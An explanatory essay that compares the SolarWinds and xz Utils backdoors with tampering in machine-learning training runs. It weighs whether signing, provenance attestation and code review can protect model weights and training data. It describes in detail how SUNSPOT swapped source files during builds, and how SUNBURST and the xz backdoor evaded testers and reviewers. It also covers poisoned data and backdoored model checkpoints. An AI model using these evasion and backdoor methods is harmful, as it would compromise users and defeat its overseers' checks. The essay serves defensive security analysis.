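# SolarWinds and the xz Utils backdoor as precedents for tampering with machine-learning training

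## How a software build corresponds to a training run

A software supply chain attack alters a program before it reaches its users, who then install the altered version themselves, usually as a routine update. In 2020 investigators found that SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, had shipped updates containing a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that gives whoever planted it access or control when a secret condition is met. The attackers had inserted it while SolarWinds's own machines were assembling the program, and the company had signed the result as genuine. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. The person who hid it had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become a maintainer, with authority to accept changes and publish releases.

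Like a software build, training an AI model turns inputs into a finished file through a long automated process, and other people then rely on that file. Security engineers have therefore proposed protecting models against tampering (a separate problem from theft) with the defences that the software industry uses against attacks like SolarWinds and the xz Utils backdoor. Whether those defences work for models depends on how closely training a model resembles building a program.

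### From source code to a signed update

The developers of a small program, such as a calculator, write source code, which is instructions in a language people can read. They keep it in a repository that records each change and who made it. In many organisations, a colleague reads a proposed change before it is accepted. The calculator also needs outside software, called dependencies, such as a library that draws windows on the screen.

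A processor cannot execute source code directly, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions. A dedicated build server usually fetches the code and its dependencies, runs the compiler, runs some tests and packages the result. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta et al., 2024), defines general terms for this process. An artifact is any stored set of bits that software takes in or puts out, such as a code library, an installable program or a dataset. A build turns input artifacts, plus some parameters, into output artifacts. A program's build pipeline is the set of automated steps and machines that do this.

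Before publishing the calculator, the developers sign it. The signing tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs that hash with a secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes this sequence for Sigstore, a widely used set of free signing tools. When a user's computer downloads the update, it computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If someone has swapped the file on the download server, the check fails.

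### From data to released weights

A model consists of code and weights. The weights are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers write code that defines the model's structure, gather data, and choose settings such as how much each training step should change the weights. A training run computes the weights from the data, code and settings. For a language model, the run repeatedly feeds in a batch of text, measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work.

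*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a real run in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI releases its data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. The team first trained a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, which took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then did two parallel runs on more specialised data, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep. Another stage trained the model to handle long documents. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that reasons and follows instructions, took about nine more days, and the team ran each of its stages several times with different settings. The work took about 56 days from start to evaluation, and the team priced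 the computing at $2.75 million.

A company may then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or upload them to a model hub, a public site for downloading models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Another team often trains a downloaded model further for its own purpose and puts the result into an application.

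### The two processes side by side

Andrej Karpathy compared training to compiling software in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, before the current worry about tampering. In his comparison, the dataset and the network's architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into a binary, which is the finished network. The comparison fits some parts of the process well and others poorly.

| Part | Software build | Training run | Match |
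|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Code that people wrote or reviewed | Training code and settings and, in effect, the data | Not clean |
| Dependencies | Libraries and build tools | Training framework, drivers, earlier models, and again the data | Clean except for data |
| Builder | Server running a fixed script, cheap to rerun | Cluster running for weeks, with restarts and human choices along the way | Partial |
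| Artifact | Program whose instructions an expert can decode | Weights that nobody can read as instructions | Not clean |
| Signature | Key holder approves a file | Key holder approves a file | Clean |
| Reviewer | Colleague who reads each change | Colleague for the code, no one for most of the data | Not clean |
| Test before release | Checks of specified behaviour | Benchmarks and sample prompts | Partial |

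Data is hard to classify in three rows of the table. Karpathy treats it as source, while Google (2023), in a post on its security blog, treats it as a dependency because the build consumes it. The label matters because software engineers review source but mostly pin and track dependencies. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used set of guidelines for protecting software from tampering on its way to users. The glossary of its *Build* track defines a source as an artifact that people directly authored or reviewed, and SLSA traces origins no further back than that. A trillion-token text collection does not meet this definition. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 30,000 years to finish the first stage of the Olmo 3 data. Yet the data shapes the model's behaviour as source code shapes a program's,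 so someone still needs to check what is in it, even if it is called a dependency.

Dataset records are also weaker than code records. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that teams clean, copy and extend datasets, often without assigning a new version number, so two training runs recorded as using the same dataset may have used different data.

The artifact row is the other bad fit. An expert with enough time can work out what a compiled program's instructions do, but cannot do the same with a model's weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that an observer can understand a model's behaviour only partially, by trying a small fraction of all possible inputs. This also weakens the last row of the table. Ordinary software tests miss backdoors too, because the tester does not know the secret condition that triggers them, but someone can still read the program's code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain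 of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this difference. It separates symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can infer from their contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour results from data and a partly random optimisation.

Training is usually less orderly than a software build. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that it often involves ad hoc steps across several systems, which no central configuration records. Because restarting a job is so expensive, many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code while it is running. The equivalent in a software build would be a server accepting new source files halfway through a compile, which would alarm most security reviewers.

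### Where tampering can enter

An attacker can change the inputs, the builder, or the finished artifact on its way to the user. SLSA sorts known attacks into finer categories, but its examples fit easily into these three. Attackers tampered with inputs when they broke into the server holding the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious changes. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build platform with an implant, malicious software that acts unseen on a machine, which altered the program during each build. In the Codecov case, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded the real one, without needing to change the source or the build.

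A software build's inputs, build system and distribution each have a counterpart in training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned early on that attackers could poison the datasets, pretrained models and software tools that developers share. The training cluster corresponds to the build system, and an attacker there could alter the code that saves checkpoints or overwrite some weights directly. Researchers have already demonstrated an attack on distribution, which they called PoisonGPT. They edited a popular open model to spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a name resembling the real publisher's.

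A signature ties a file to a key at the moment of signing, so it only protects against tampering after that point. The tampered SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the malicious code was added before signing. OpenSSF (2025), the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that maintains a standard for signing models, says a signature lets a recipient verify that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. When Google (2025) launched a model-signing library, it wrote that the guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An attack on training infrastructure like the one on SolarWinds's build system would violate that assumption.

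Signing can still protect steps before the final upload. Each checkpoint saved during a weeks-long training run is a small delivery, because it sits in storage until the next stage or a restart loads it. The library that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe can sign every checkpoint, which stops an attacker from substituting a corrupted one after an interruption. They left the option off by default in 2024 because checkpoints are huge and signing added delay. Sigstore's published figures for its model-signing tool suggest that the delay is modest at small scale, with a 14-gigabyte model taking 2.1 seconds to sign. However, if the machine that computed a checkpoint was compromised, the checkpoint may be corrupted before it is signed.

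Engineers record information about the builder in a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which inputs, steps and machine produced an artifact. Under SLSA, the build platform itself issues this statement, and higher levels require stronger protection against forgery. Chaudhuri and colleagues say those levels are particularly hard to reach for training runs because the runs are long and difficult to isolate from outside interference.

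### Two positions on transfer

Some engineers hold that methods for securing software also work for machine learning. Newman, writing for Chainguard, a company that sells software supply chain security, says in *Securing the machine learning supply chain* that the way to secure machine learning is "the same way we secure the software supply chain". Google, which has less commercial interest in the claim, takes a similar view. Its 2023 post calls training a build and concludes, "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA." The 2024 white paper argues that existing solutions "can and should be extended" to AI. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, written for the OpenSSF working group on AI, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) list what goes into a model beyond ordinary software and judge the supply chain risks "mostly the same".

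These verdicts are not independent. Mihai Maruseac is an author of the white paper, the OpenSSF post and *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Sigstore for open models. SLSA began as Google's internal system. It is natural that the people who know these tools best recommend them, but they also attach more conditions than the slogans suggest. The 2023 post dismisses special extensions, then immediately adds that SLSA needs more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. The ready-made build platforms it recommends are for models that train without specialised processors, which rules out every large language model. In *Same same but also different*, also Google guidance, Chuvakin (2025) expects existing measures to adapt readily but warns against copying the risk model of ordinary software, because of the data and the opacity of the weights.

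Cesarano and Monperrus take the opposite view, writing that the mechanisms that protect ordinary software "do not transfer to AI systems". Their central case is an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint. The cluster signs the checkpoint, the attestation is valid, and the users' checks all pass. They say frameworks such as SLSA "relocate" the gap, so that users must trust whoever attests to the file instead of the file itself.

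Software builds and training runs can both be compromised, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that they differ in what an outsider can check when the builder can't be trusted. An outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from the same source and compare hashes, but they hold that repeating a training run gives different weights even when nobody has interfered. They would therefore reserve attestation for the training step and keep ordinary hash checks for steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data and converting the finished model to another format. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a middle position, describing a framework that joins software guarantees to AI-specific records as an open challenge.

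### What an argument from precedent has to show

Much of this dispute is about which software defences transfer to training, and against which attacks. "Software supply chain security" covers signing, code review, attestation, independent rebuilding and more, and some of these may transfer even if others don't. Anyone who cites SolarWinds or xz to support a particular defence for training has to show that training has the same weakness, that an attacker has a similar opportunity to exploit it, and that the defence works there for the same reason it works in software.

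Signing can reveal a swapped download of model weights just as it can for a program. An intruder on a model hub can replace a file, and users cannot tell by looking at it, but the file's hash changes. Code review carries over to training data much less well. Bad data can enter a model as bad code enters a program, and an outsider may find it easier to get bad data in by publishing a web page than to get bad code in by winning over a maintainer. But code review works because a person reads the change and understands what it will do. Nobody reads most training data, and someone who did might not be able to predict its effect on the weights.

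It is harder to judge how closely a build server corresponds to a training cluster. Others accept the output of both machines without seeing how it was produced, so the two seem to share a weakness. But the SolarWinds implant had a new chance to tamper at every build, while an intruder in a training run gets one long job with many restarts and hand-offs. The remedy may differ most, because rebuilding a small program to check it costs almost nothing, while repeating the Olmo 3 run once would cost another $2.75 million. Comparing the two runs would be useful only if an honest repeat were known to give the same weights, or weights close enough to tell tampering from chance.

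## What the SolarWinds investigation found

Orion, the SolarWinds product that the attackers altered, monitors an organisation's computer network and manages the devices on it. Many large companies and US federal agencies ran it, and because it needs wide access to the network, a backdoor in it was very useful to spies. The two main pieces of malicious software were SUNSPOT, an implant on SolarWinds's build server, and SUNBURST, the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted into Orion. Customers then installed the altered software themselves. Investigators found SUNBURST before SUNSPOT because the people who uncovered the attack worked for a customer.

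### How FireEye traced an intrusion to an update

FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack while investigating a break-in to its own systems. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), staff looked into an alert in late November 2020 that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case for weeks. They learned that the intruders had taken tools that FireEye used to test its customers' defences. The company announced the theft on 8 December, before it knew how the attackers had got in.

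Mandia described the rest of the investigation at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running SolarWinds software, and the investigators took that software apart after exhausting every other lead. The update held 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were executable, and decompiling them produced more than a million lines of assembly code, a human-readable form of machine instructions. The investigators found the backdoor there, in what Mandia called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

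FireEye examined Orion only because the attackers had gone on to steal from FireEye and had tripped an alarm on an unrelated system. Nobody discovered the tampering by checking the update before installing it. *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, which SolarWinds published on 11 January 2021, describes two earlier customer support cases that the company thought, in hindsight, might have been related. SolarWinds had investigated one of the cases with the customer and two outside security firms, but none of them had found the cause.

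### What SUNBURST did on a customer's machine

The backdoor consisted of almost 4,000 lines of code in one of Orion's library files, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020). (Solorigate was Microsoft's name for SUNBURST.) The attackers gave the code an unremarkable name, OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, that blended in with the rest of Orion's code. They added a few lines to a routine that Orion already ran periodically, and these lines started the backdoor in parallel with the routine, so Orion kept working normally.

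SUNBURST ran many checks before doing anything else. It waited until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old. It confirmed that the expected Orion process had loaded it, looked for security and analysis tools, and checked that it could find a genuine SolarWinds server on the internet. It quit if the name of its network contained "solarwinds" or looked like that of a test network. The backdoor stayed hidden unless these secret conditions were met, so a SolarWinds tester who ran the finished update on a company machine would probably have seen Orion behave normally.

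If the checks succeeded, the backdoor, SUNBURST, looked up a domain name containing an encoded form of the victim's network name. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that this let the attackers choose which victims to pursue. Some replies made SUNBURST shut down permanently. Others directed it to a second server, which sent commands to run programs, transfer files or restart the machine. SUNBURST disguised its communication with this server as routine Orion traffic.

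The attackers then installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, on the networks of the victims they cared about most. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) describes how they kept it separate from SUNBURST, the backdoor in Orion. They changed a Windows setting so that an unrelated system process would eventually launch Cobalt Strike, and then erased the change. A defender who caught Cobalt Strike would find nothing connecting it to Orion. Microsoft thought the attackers considered the Orion backdoor too valuable to risk exposing through Cobalt Strike, which defenders were more likely to notice.

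### How SUNSPOT changed the build

FireEye and Microsoft could study SUNBURST in the files that customers had received, but those files did not show how it had got there. An implant on a SolarWinds build server had inserted it. *SUNSPOT*, a report by the security firm CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired, describes the implant in enough detail to follow it through a single build.

SUNSPOT ran under a file name similar to a standard Windows component's, and a scheduled task restarted it each time the server booted. Once a second it searched the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation. It searched this often because it had to change a source file before the compiler read it. When SUNSPOT found MsBuild, it read the tool's memory to see which project it was building, and left the build alone if the project was not Orion.

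If the software being built was Orion, SUNSPOT computed the hash of a source file called InventoryManager.cs and compared it with a stored value, much as defenders use hashes to check that a file is exactly what they expect. The attackers had prepared a replacement for one exact version of this file. If SolarWinds's developers had edited it since, swapping in the replacement might have caused an error, which would have led someone to investigate. SUNSPOT carried the replacement in encrypted form, so it also checked the hash of the decrypted text, because a failed decryption could have passed garbage to the compiler.

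When both hashes matched, SUNSPOT saved a copy of the original file, wrote the altered version under a temporary name and moved it into the original's place. The compiler then treated it like any other source file. The altered file turned off compiler warnings around the added lines, because developers could have seen any warnings in the build log. The added lines also discarded any error from starting the backdoor, which presumably kept a fault in the attackers' code from crashing Orion.

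SUNSPOT waited for MsBuild to finish, then restored the original file and deleted its backup. Anyone who opened the folder afterwards would have seen the correct source. The attackers could also shut the implant down safely with a signal that made it finish any swap in progress before quitting. Killing it during a swap could have left the source partly altered and broken the build.

Most of these precautions guard against a strange or failed build that would make a developer curious. CrowdStrike likewise concluded that the attackers worked hard to hide from SolarWinds's developers. Before writing the tool, the attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the Orion build, including the exact contents of one file.

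### Why review, the repository and the signature missed it

About five months into its investigation, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had never modified its source code repository. Code review could not catch the tampering because reviewers read only the changes proposed to the repository. The attackers instead altered a source file on a build machine, where reviewers had no reason to look, and the altered file was in place only while a build was running. The repository's history was accurate and complete, but the program SolarWinds shipped did not match the code in the repository.

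Code signing did not protect Orion's users, because the backdoor was already in the software when SolarWinds signed it. The attackers therefore did not have to steal a signing key or forge a signature. FireEye found that SolarWinds had signed one of the backdoored files in the normal way on 24 March 2020. Microsoft pointed out that the signature helped the attackers, because systems let signed code from a known company take privileged actions with less scrutiny.

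The valid signature implied that the attackers had reached SolarWinds's own development or distribution systems, since altering the file after it was signed would have invalidated the signature. Microsoft drew that inference on 18 December 2020, several weeks before CrowdStrike described SUNSPOT.

Whether better records would have exposed the swap depends on which machine produced them. A provenance attestation from the build server might well have named the right version of the repository, because the server had fetched that version. Checking every source file at the moment of compilation might have caught the altered one, although an implant able to read other programs' memory might have interfered with a check on the same machine. Rebuilding the program somewhere the attackers have not reached and comparing the results is more robust. SolarWinds later adopted a version of this, building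 its software in three separate environments.

Very little in this method was specific to SolarWinds. To target another company's build, the attackers would have needed a different project name, source file and replacement text, but the waiting, swapping and restoring could have stayed the same. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that changing the build process instead of the source made the attack "more portable". SolarWinds's new chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, similarly said that the company's build process was common across the industry. The technical analysis supports this claim, though SolarWinds had an obvious interest in presenting its weakness as one that other companies shared.

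### The dates, and how they moved

In October 2019 the attackers tested their method by inserting harmless code into an Orion release. Microsoft identified this code as empty classes, which are containers for code with nothing in them. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds sent the release to customers, and TechTarget reported that the test insertions continued through November. The attackers learned from the test that a change made on the build server would pass through all the later steps and reach users. Nobody caught them during the test, although it gave defenders a chance to do so before any customer had a working backdoor.

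CrowdStrike's copy of SUNSPOT has a build timestamp of 20 February 2020. If that date is right, this copy cannot have carried out the October test. SolarWinds called the February tool an "updated version", which suggests that an earlier one existed. Timestamps in this case may be unreliable, because Microsoft found second-stage files on some victims' machines that had arrived before their supposed compilation dates. CrowdStrike wrote only that SUNSPOT was "likely" built on the February date, but noted that the date fitted the rest of the timeline.

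The tainted releases came out between March and June 2020. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds's build environment. Microsoft suggests that by then they had reached enough interesting targets and wanted to concentrate on those. It estimates that they had started working by hand inside victims' networks as early as May. After the removal, someone who examined a new Orion release would have found no backdoor, although customers who had installed the earlier updates could still be running it.

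The start date changed more than any other part of the timeline. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security specified 4 September. SolarWinds later reported that investigators had found evidence that the attackers had stolen credentials and had lasting access to the software development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before the October test. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites the chief executive in placing the breach as early as January 2019.

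| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Attackers gain access to SolarWinds's systems | SolarWinds, GAO |
| 4 September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in the company's first timeline | Krebs on Security |
| October 2019 | Orion release carries harmless test code | SolarWinds, Microsoft |
| 20 February 2020 | Build timestamp of the recovered SUNSPOT | CrowdStrike |
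| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds publishes releases containing SUNBURST | SolarWinds |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from the build environment | SolarWinds |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye notices the intrusion into its own network | Mandia |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds | Mandia |

On the revised timeline, the intruders had most of a year to study how SolarWinds built Orion before their successful test. The first timeline put only weeks between the break-in and that test, which would have been very fast. The intruders were inside the company for nearly two years before anyone told SolarWinds about the breach.

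### Counting the victims

According to SolarWinds's download records, at most 18,000 customers received a tainted version, though news reports often gave that figure as the number of victims. Some of these customers never installed it, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. Only a very small proportion of the rest showed any activity with the attackers' command server. From a sample of internet address lookups, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

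The US government gave a different count in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). On 17 February, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, said that the hackers had compromised 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that the number might grow. Six days later, Mandia told the senators that Microsoft had identified about 60 victim organisations from what it could see in its cloud services.

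The government's total of about 109 and SolarWinds's "fewer than 100" may measure different things. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had evidence that the same attackers also got into networks without using Orion, and it was investigating incidents where it had found no affected SolarWinds software. The total number of victims in the campaign can therefore be higher than the number the attackers reached through SUNBURST. SolarWinds had good reason to prefer the lower figure, but that figure is consistent with Microsoft's observation that most of the backdoored machines it studied made the first contact and then did nothing significant.

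Tampering with one build exposed thousands of organisations to a backdoor at once, and the attackers could then ignore nearly all of them. For most customers, the update worked normally for months even though it contained the backdoor, so their good experience with it was no evidence that it was safe.

### What the forensic evidence can establish

Investigators can be most certain about what the recovered code does. Thousands of organisations had copies of SUNBURST, and FireEye and Microsoft each analysed it and published descriptions that largely agree. CrowdStrike published SUNSPOT's hash and detection rules, so other researchers can recognise the same file. Claims about what happened inside SolarWinds have less independent support. For example, SolarWinds and firms it had hired found that the attackers did not alter the repository. Outsiders cannot check this finding as they can check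 the backdoor, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. It fits the design of SUNSPOT, which an attacker who could edit the repository unnoticed would have had little reason to build.

The recovered code also does not establish what else the attackers may have done. SUNSPOT could replace several files, although the copy that CrowdStrike examined was set up to replace only one. SolarWinds reported finding no trace of SUNBURST in more than 70 other products, but this is weaker evidence that those products contained no other, unknown backdoor. The company could not determine the contents of files that the attackers had collected and moved, though it believed that some held source code.

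Analysis of the implant also did not establish who the attackers were. CrowdStrike declined to name a culprit from its analysis, and its chief executive told the senators that the firm could neither corroborate nor contradict the US government's view that the attackers were probably Russian. In April 2021 the US and British governments formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks.

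Much of the evidence on victims' networks was lost or never recorded. Six federal agencies told GAO that they had been unable to generate and keep enough records to work out what had happened on their systems (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). GAO also warned that the attackers might still have hidden access to some networks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that only the attackers knew everything they had done, and that the companies and the government each knew part of it.

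The largest gap in the findings is how the attackers first got in, which SolarWinds never established. It narrowed the most likely routes to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee, for instance with a phishing email, but said this list might not be complete. It did rule out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, gave a more specific account when it sued SolarWinds in 2023 for allegedly misleading investors about its security. The complaint, as quoted by the trade publication CRN in *SEC*, alleged that the attackers entered through the company's remote-access system, or VPN, in January 2019, using a device that SolarWinds did not manage. An engineer had warned about the VPN the previous June. The SEC called this the earliest confirmed access but conceded, in a passage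 quoted by TechTarget, that the attackers might have entered earlier by other means. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, as it announced in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), so the allegation never went to trial.

Because of this gap, engineers do not know which measure would have kept the attackers out of SolarWinds. They do know precisely how SUNSPOT altered a build, so they can design checks that would expose the same trick on another build server or on a training cluster.

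## What the xz Utils investigation found

XZ Utils is compression software built around a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin, a developer in Finland, designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and the format became a common way to compress software archives and copies of the Linux kernel. Collin maintained the project alone and without pay. Two versions from early 2024, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor aimed at OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote Linux machines.

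OpenSSH does not use the compression library liblzma directly. But several Linux distributions (projects that ship complete Linux systems), including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, modify OpenSSH's login service to report its status to systemd, the program that starts a system's other services. The systemd library they add to do this loaded liblzma, so code hidden in liblzma could run inside the login service.

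Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, the xz attacker worked mostly in public, on a mailing list and in a repository that anyone could read. The technical record begins with *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the message in which Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, announced his discovery. Within days, the programmer Russ Cox set out the order of events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) on his blog, research!rsc. Collin later reviewed his former co-maintainer's changes one by one and published his notes on the website of his project, Tukaani.

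### From a first patch to release rights

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz mailing list a patch that added a file of text-editor settings. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Cox considers these patches and the ones that followed harmless even in hindsight. Also in 2021, the same person made a more suspicious change to a different project, libarchive. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the change replaced a printing function with a variant long known to be less secure, and nobody noticed at the time.

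Collin accepted Jia Tan's first patch in February 2022 and had accepted four by 22 April. That day an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that another of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, and wrote that "patches spend years on this mailing list". In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future.

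The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that he had not lost interest but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar answered, "Right now you choke your repo." Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, then told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand one of the two versions to somebody else. On 22 June Kumar asked why Jia Tan could not add the waiting patch to the repository directly. A week later Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

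Cox says of the pressure on Collin that "it worked." The order of events fits that, although Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the messages and in reply to a fairly polite question. He was overstretched and had found a capable helper, so he might eventually have shared the work without being bullied, but the complaints probably made it happen sooner.

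Jia Tan gained authority in small steps. In September 2022 Jia Tan told the mailing list what the next major version would contain, and in October joined the project's GitHub organisation. Version 5.2.8, dated 13 November, named Jia Tan beside Collin as a maintainer, as the copy in FreeBSD's *git* records shows. At the end of that month Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached them both. On 30 December, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a batch of changes directly to the repository, which is the first firm evidence of commit rights.

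Jia Tan next gained the right to publish releases. According to Collin's notes on Tukaani, Jia Tan marked version 5.4.2 in the repository, but Collin himself created and signed the release tarball, the archive of source files that users and distributions download. Cox's timeline mistakenly lists 5.4.2 as the first release Jia Tan built, in March 2023. Jia Tan then created and signed the tarballs for five later releases before 5.6.0. Collin has since checked all five and found nothing malicious.

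### The changes of 2023

Several changes from 2023 look different in hindsight. In March Jia Tan asked to receive the reports on xz from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that looks for bugs by feeding programs random input. In June an account named Hans Jansen contributed patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function for the computer's processor each time a program starts. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. The backdoor later took control during this selection step, because certain tables in memory that tell a program where to find its functions can still be changed then. In July Jia Tan turned the selection feature off in OSS-Fuzz's builds, saying that it clashed with an error-checking tool.

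Cox reads the June change as important preparation, but concedes that it could have been an innocent optimisation and that the July change may have been innocent too. Collin's notes place the first commit that prepared for the backdoor in January 2024. He had rewritten part of the June change himself, and he describes its faults as ordinary. Both men could be right, since an attacker can use a feature that somebody added honestly. If so, the technical plan may be much younger than the campaign to win Collin's trust. The main reason to suspect the June patches is that their contributor, Jansen, has no other presence on the internet and returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

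In January 2024 Jia Tan also moved the project's web page to GitHub, where Jia Tan could edit it. According to *xz backdoor* (Collin, 2024), Collin kept sole control of the main website and his own copy of the repository throughout. This helped a great deal after GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts, because Collin still had a copy that Jia Tan had never been able to access.

### Five weeks in 2024

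Jia Tan held commit rights for almost fourteen months before using them to plant the backdoor. Cox's timeline gives the dates of later events.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Jia Tan adds the hidden code to the repository, inside test files |
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, whose tarball activates that code |
| 26 February | Debian adds 5.6.0 to "unstable", its development version |
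| 27 February | Jia Tan starts emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version adopted |
| 29 February | A developer proposes that systemd's library stop loading liblzma |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start seeing memory errors in liblzma |
| 5 March | systemd accepts the proposal; Debian moves 5.6.0 to "testing", its next stage |
| 9 March | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor |
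| 25 March | Hans Jansen asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian adopts 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1; Freund privately reports the backdoor |
| 29 March | Freund publishes his findings |

The proposal to change systemd would have cut the only path from liblzma to the login service. Its author was trimming unneeded dependencies and didn't know about the attack. Since developers had already mentioned the idea twice in late January, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker learned of it and rushed. Rushing would help explain why the first version of the backdoor was faulty, but nobody has confirmed Beaumont's theory.

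The memory errors were a more immediate threat to the backdoor because they appeared in the function through which it started. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had reported them, and the distributions' developers were bound to investigate. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a fake fix as a distraction. The next day Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files that held the attack code, explaining that "a constant seed was used to recreate these files". Meanwhile, users of the Gentoo distribution were reporting crashes that seem to have come from an accidental bug in Jansen's feature. Jia Tan fixed that bug too, so the repairs to the backdoor appeared among legitimate ones.

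The requests to adopt the new version also looked routine, because upstream developers often ask distributions to take a new release. Several other accounts with no history elsewhere supported Jansen's request to Debian, much as similar accounts had supported the complaints about Collin two years before.

### How the backdoor worked

The attacker hid nearly all of the backdoor's code in the repository, disguised as two compressed files in the test data folder. The script that extracted and activated it was only in the release tarball.

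A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test how it handles them. According to a note in the xz test folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files were handmade, byte by byte, so no more readable source for them existed. A reviewer would therefore expect a new test file to be unreadable, and one of the attacker's two files had a name that marked it as corrupt. Freund remarked that no test in version 5.6.0 used the attacker's files, but according to Collin's notes, the test script picks up every file in the folder automatically. If so, the project's own tests would have unpacked the attacker's files without anyone learning what was in them.

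The harmful code entered the project inside test files, as data that nobody expected to read, so this part of the attack resembles the poisoning of a training dataset. But the test files could do nothing without a separate script to unpack and run the code, which is why Collin left them in the repository's history. Poisoned training data needs no such script, because the ordinary training process acts on it.

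The script could go unnoticed in the tarball because tarballs and repositories normally differ. Projects of this kind generate some helper files when they package a release, so that users need fewer tools to build it. One of these, build-to-host.m4, is a standard file in many projects. Collin's notes confirm that leaving it out of the repository was correct practice. The attacker put an altered copy in the tarball, where a file with that name aroused no suspicion.

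When somebody built xz from the tarball, the altered helper extracted a second script from one of the test files. That script continued only on a Linux machine with an x86-64 processor, using the GNU compiler and linker, and only when the build was producing a package in the Debian format or in RPM, the format that Fedora uses. A developer who compiled xz by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. If all the conditions were met, the script assembled the backdoor from scattered pieces of the other test file and had the compiler build it into liblzma.

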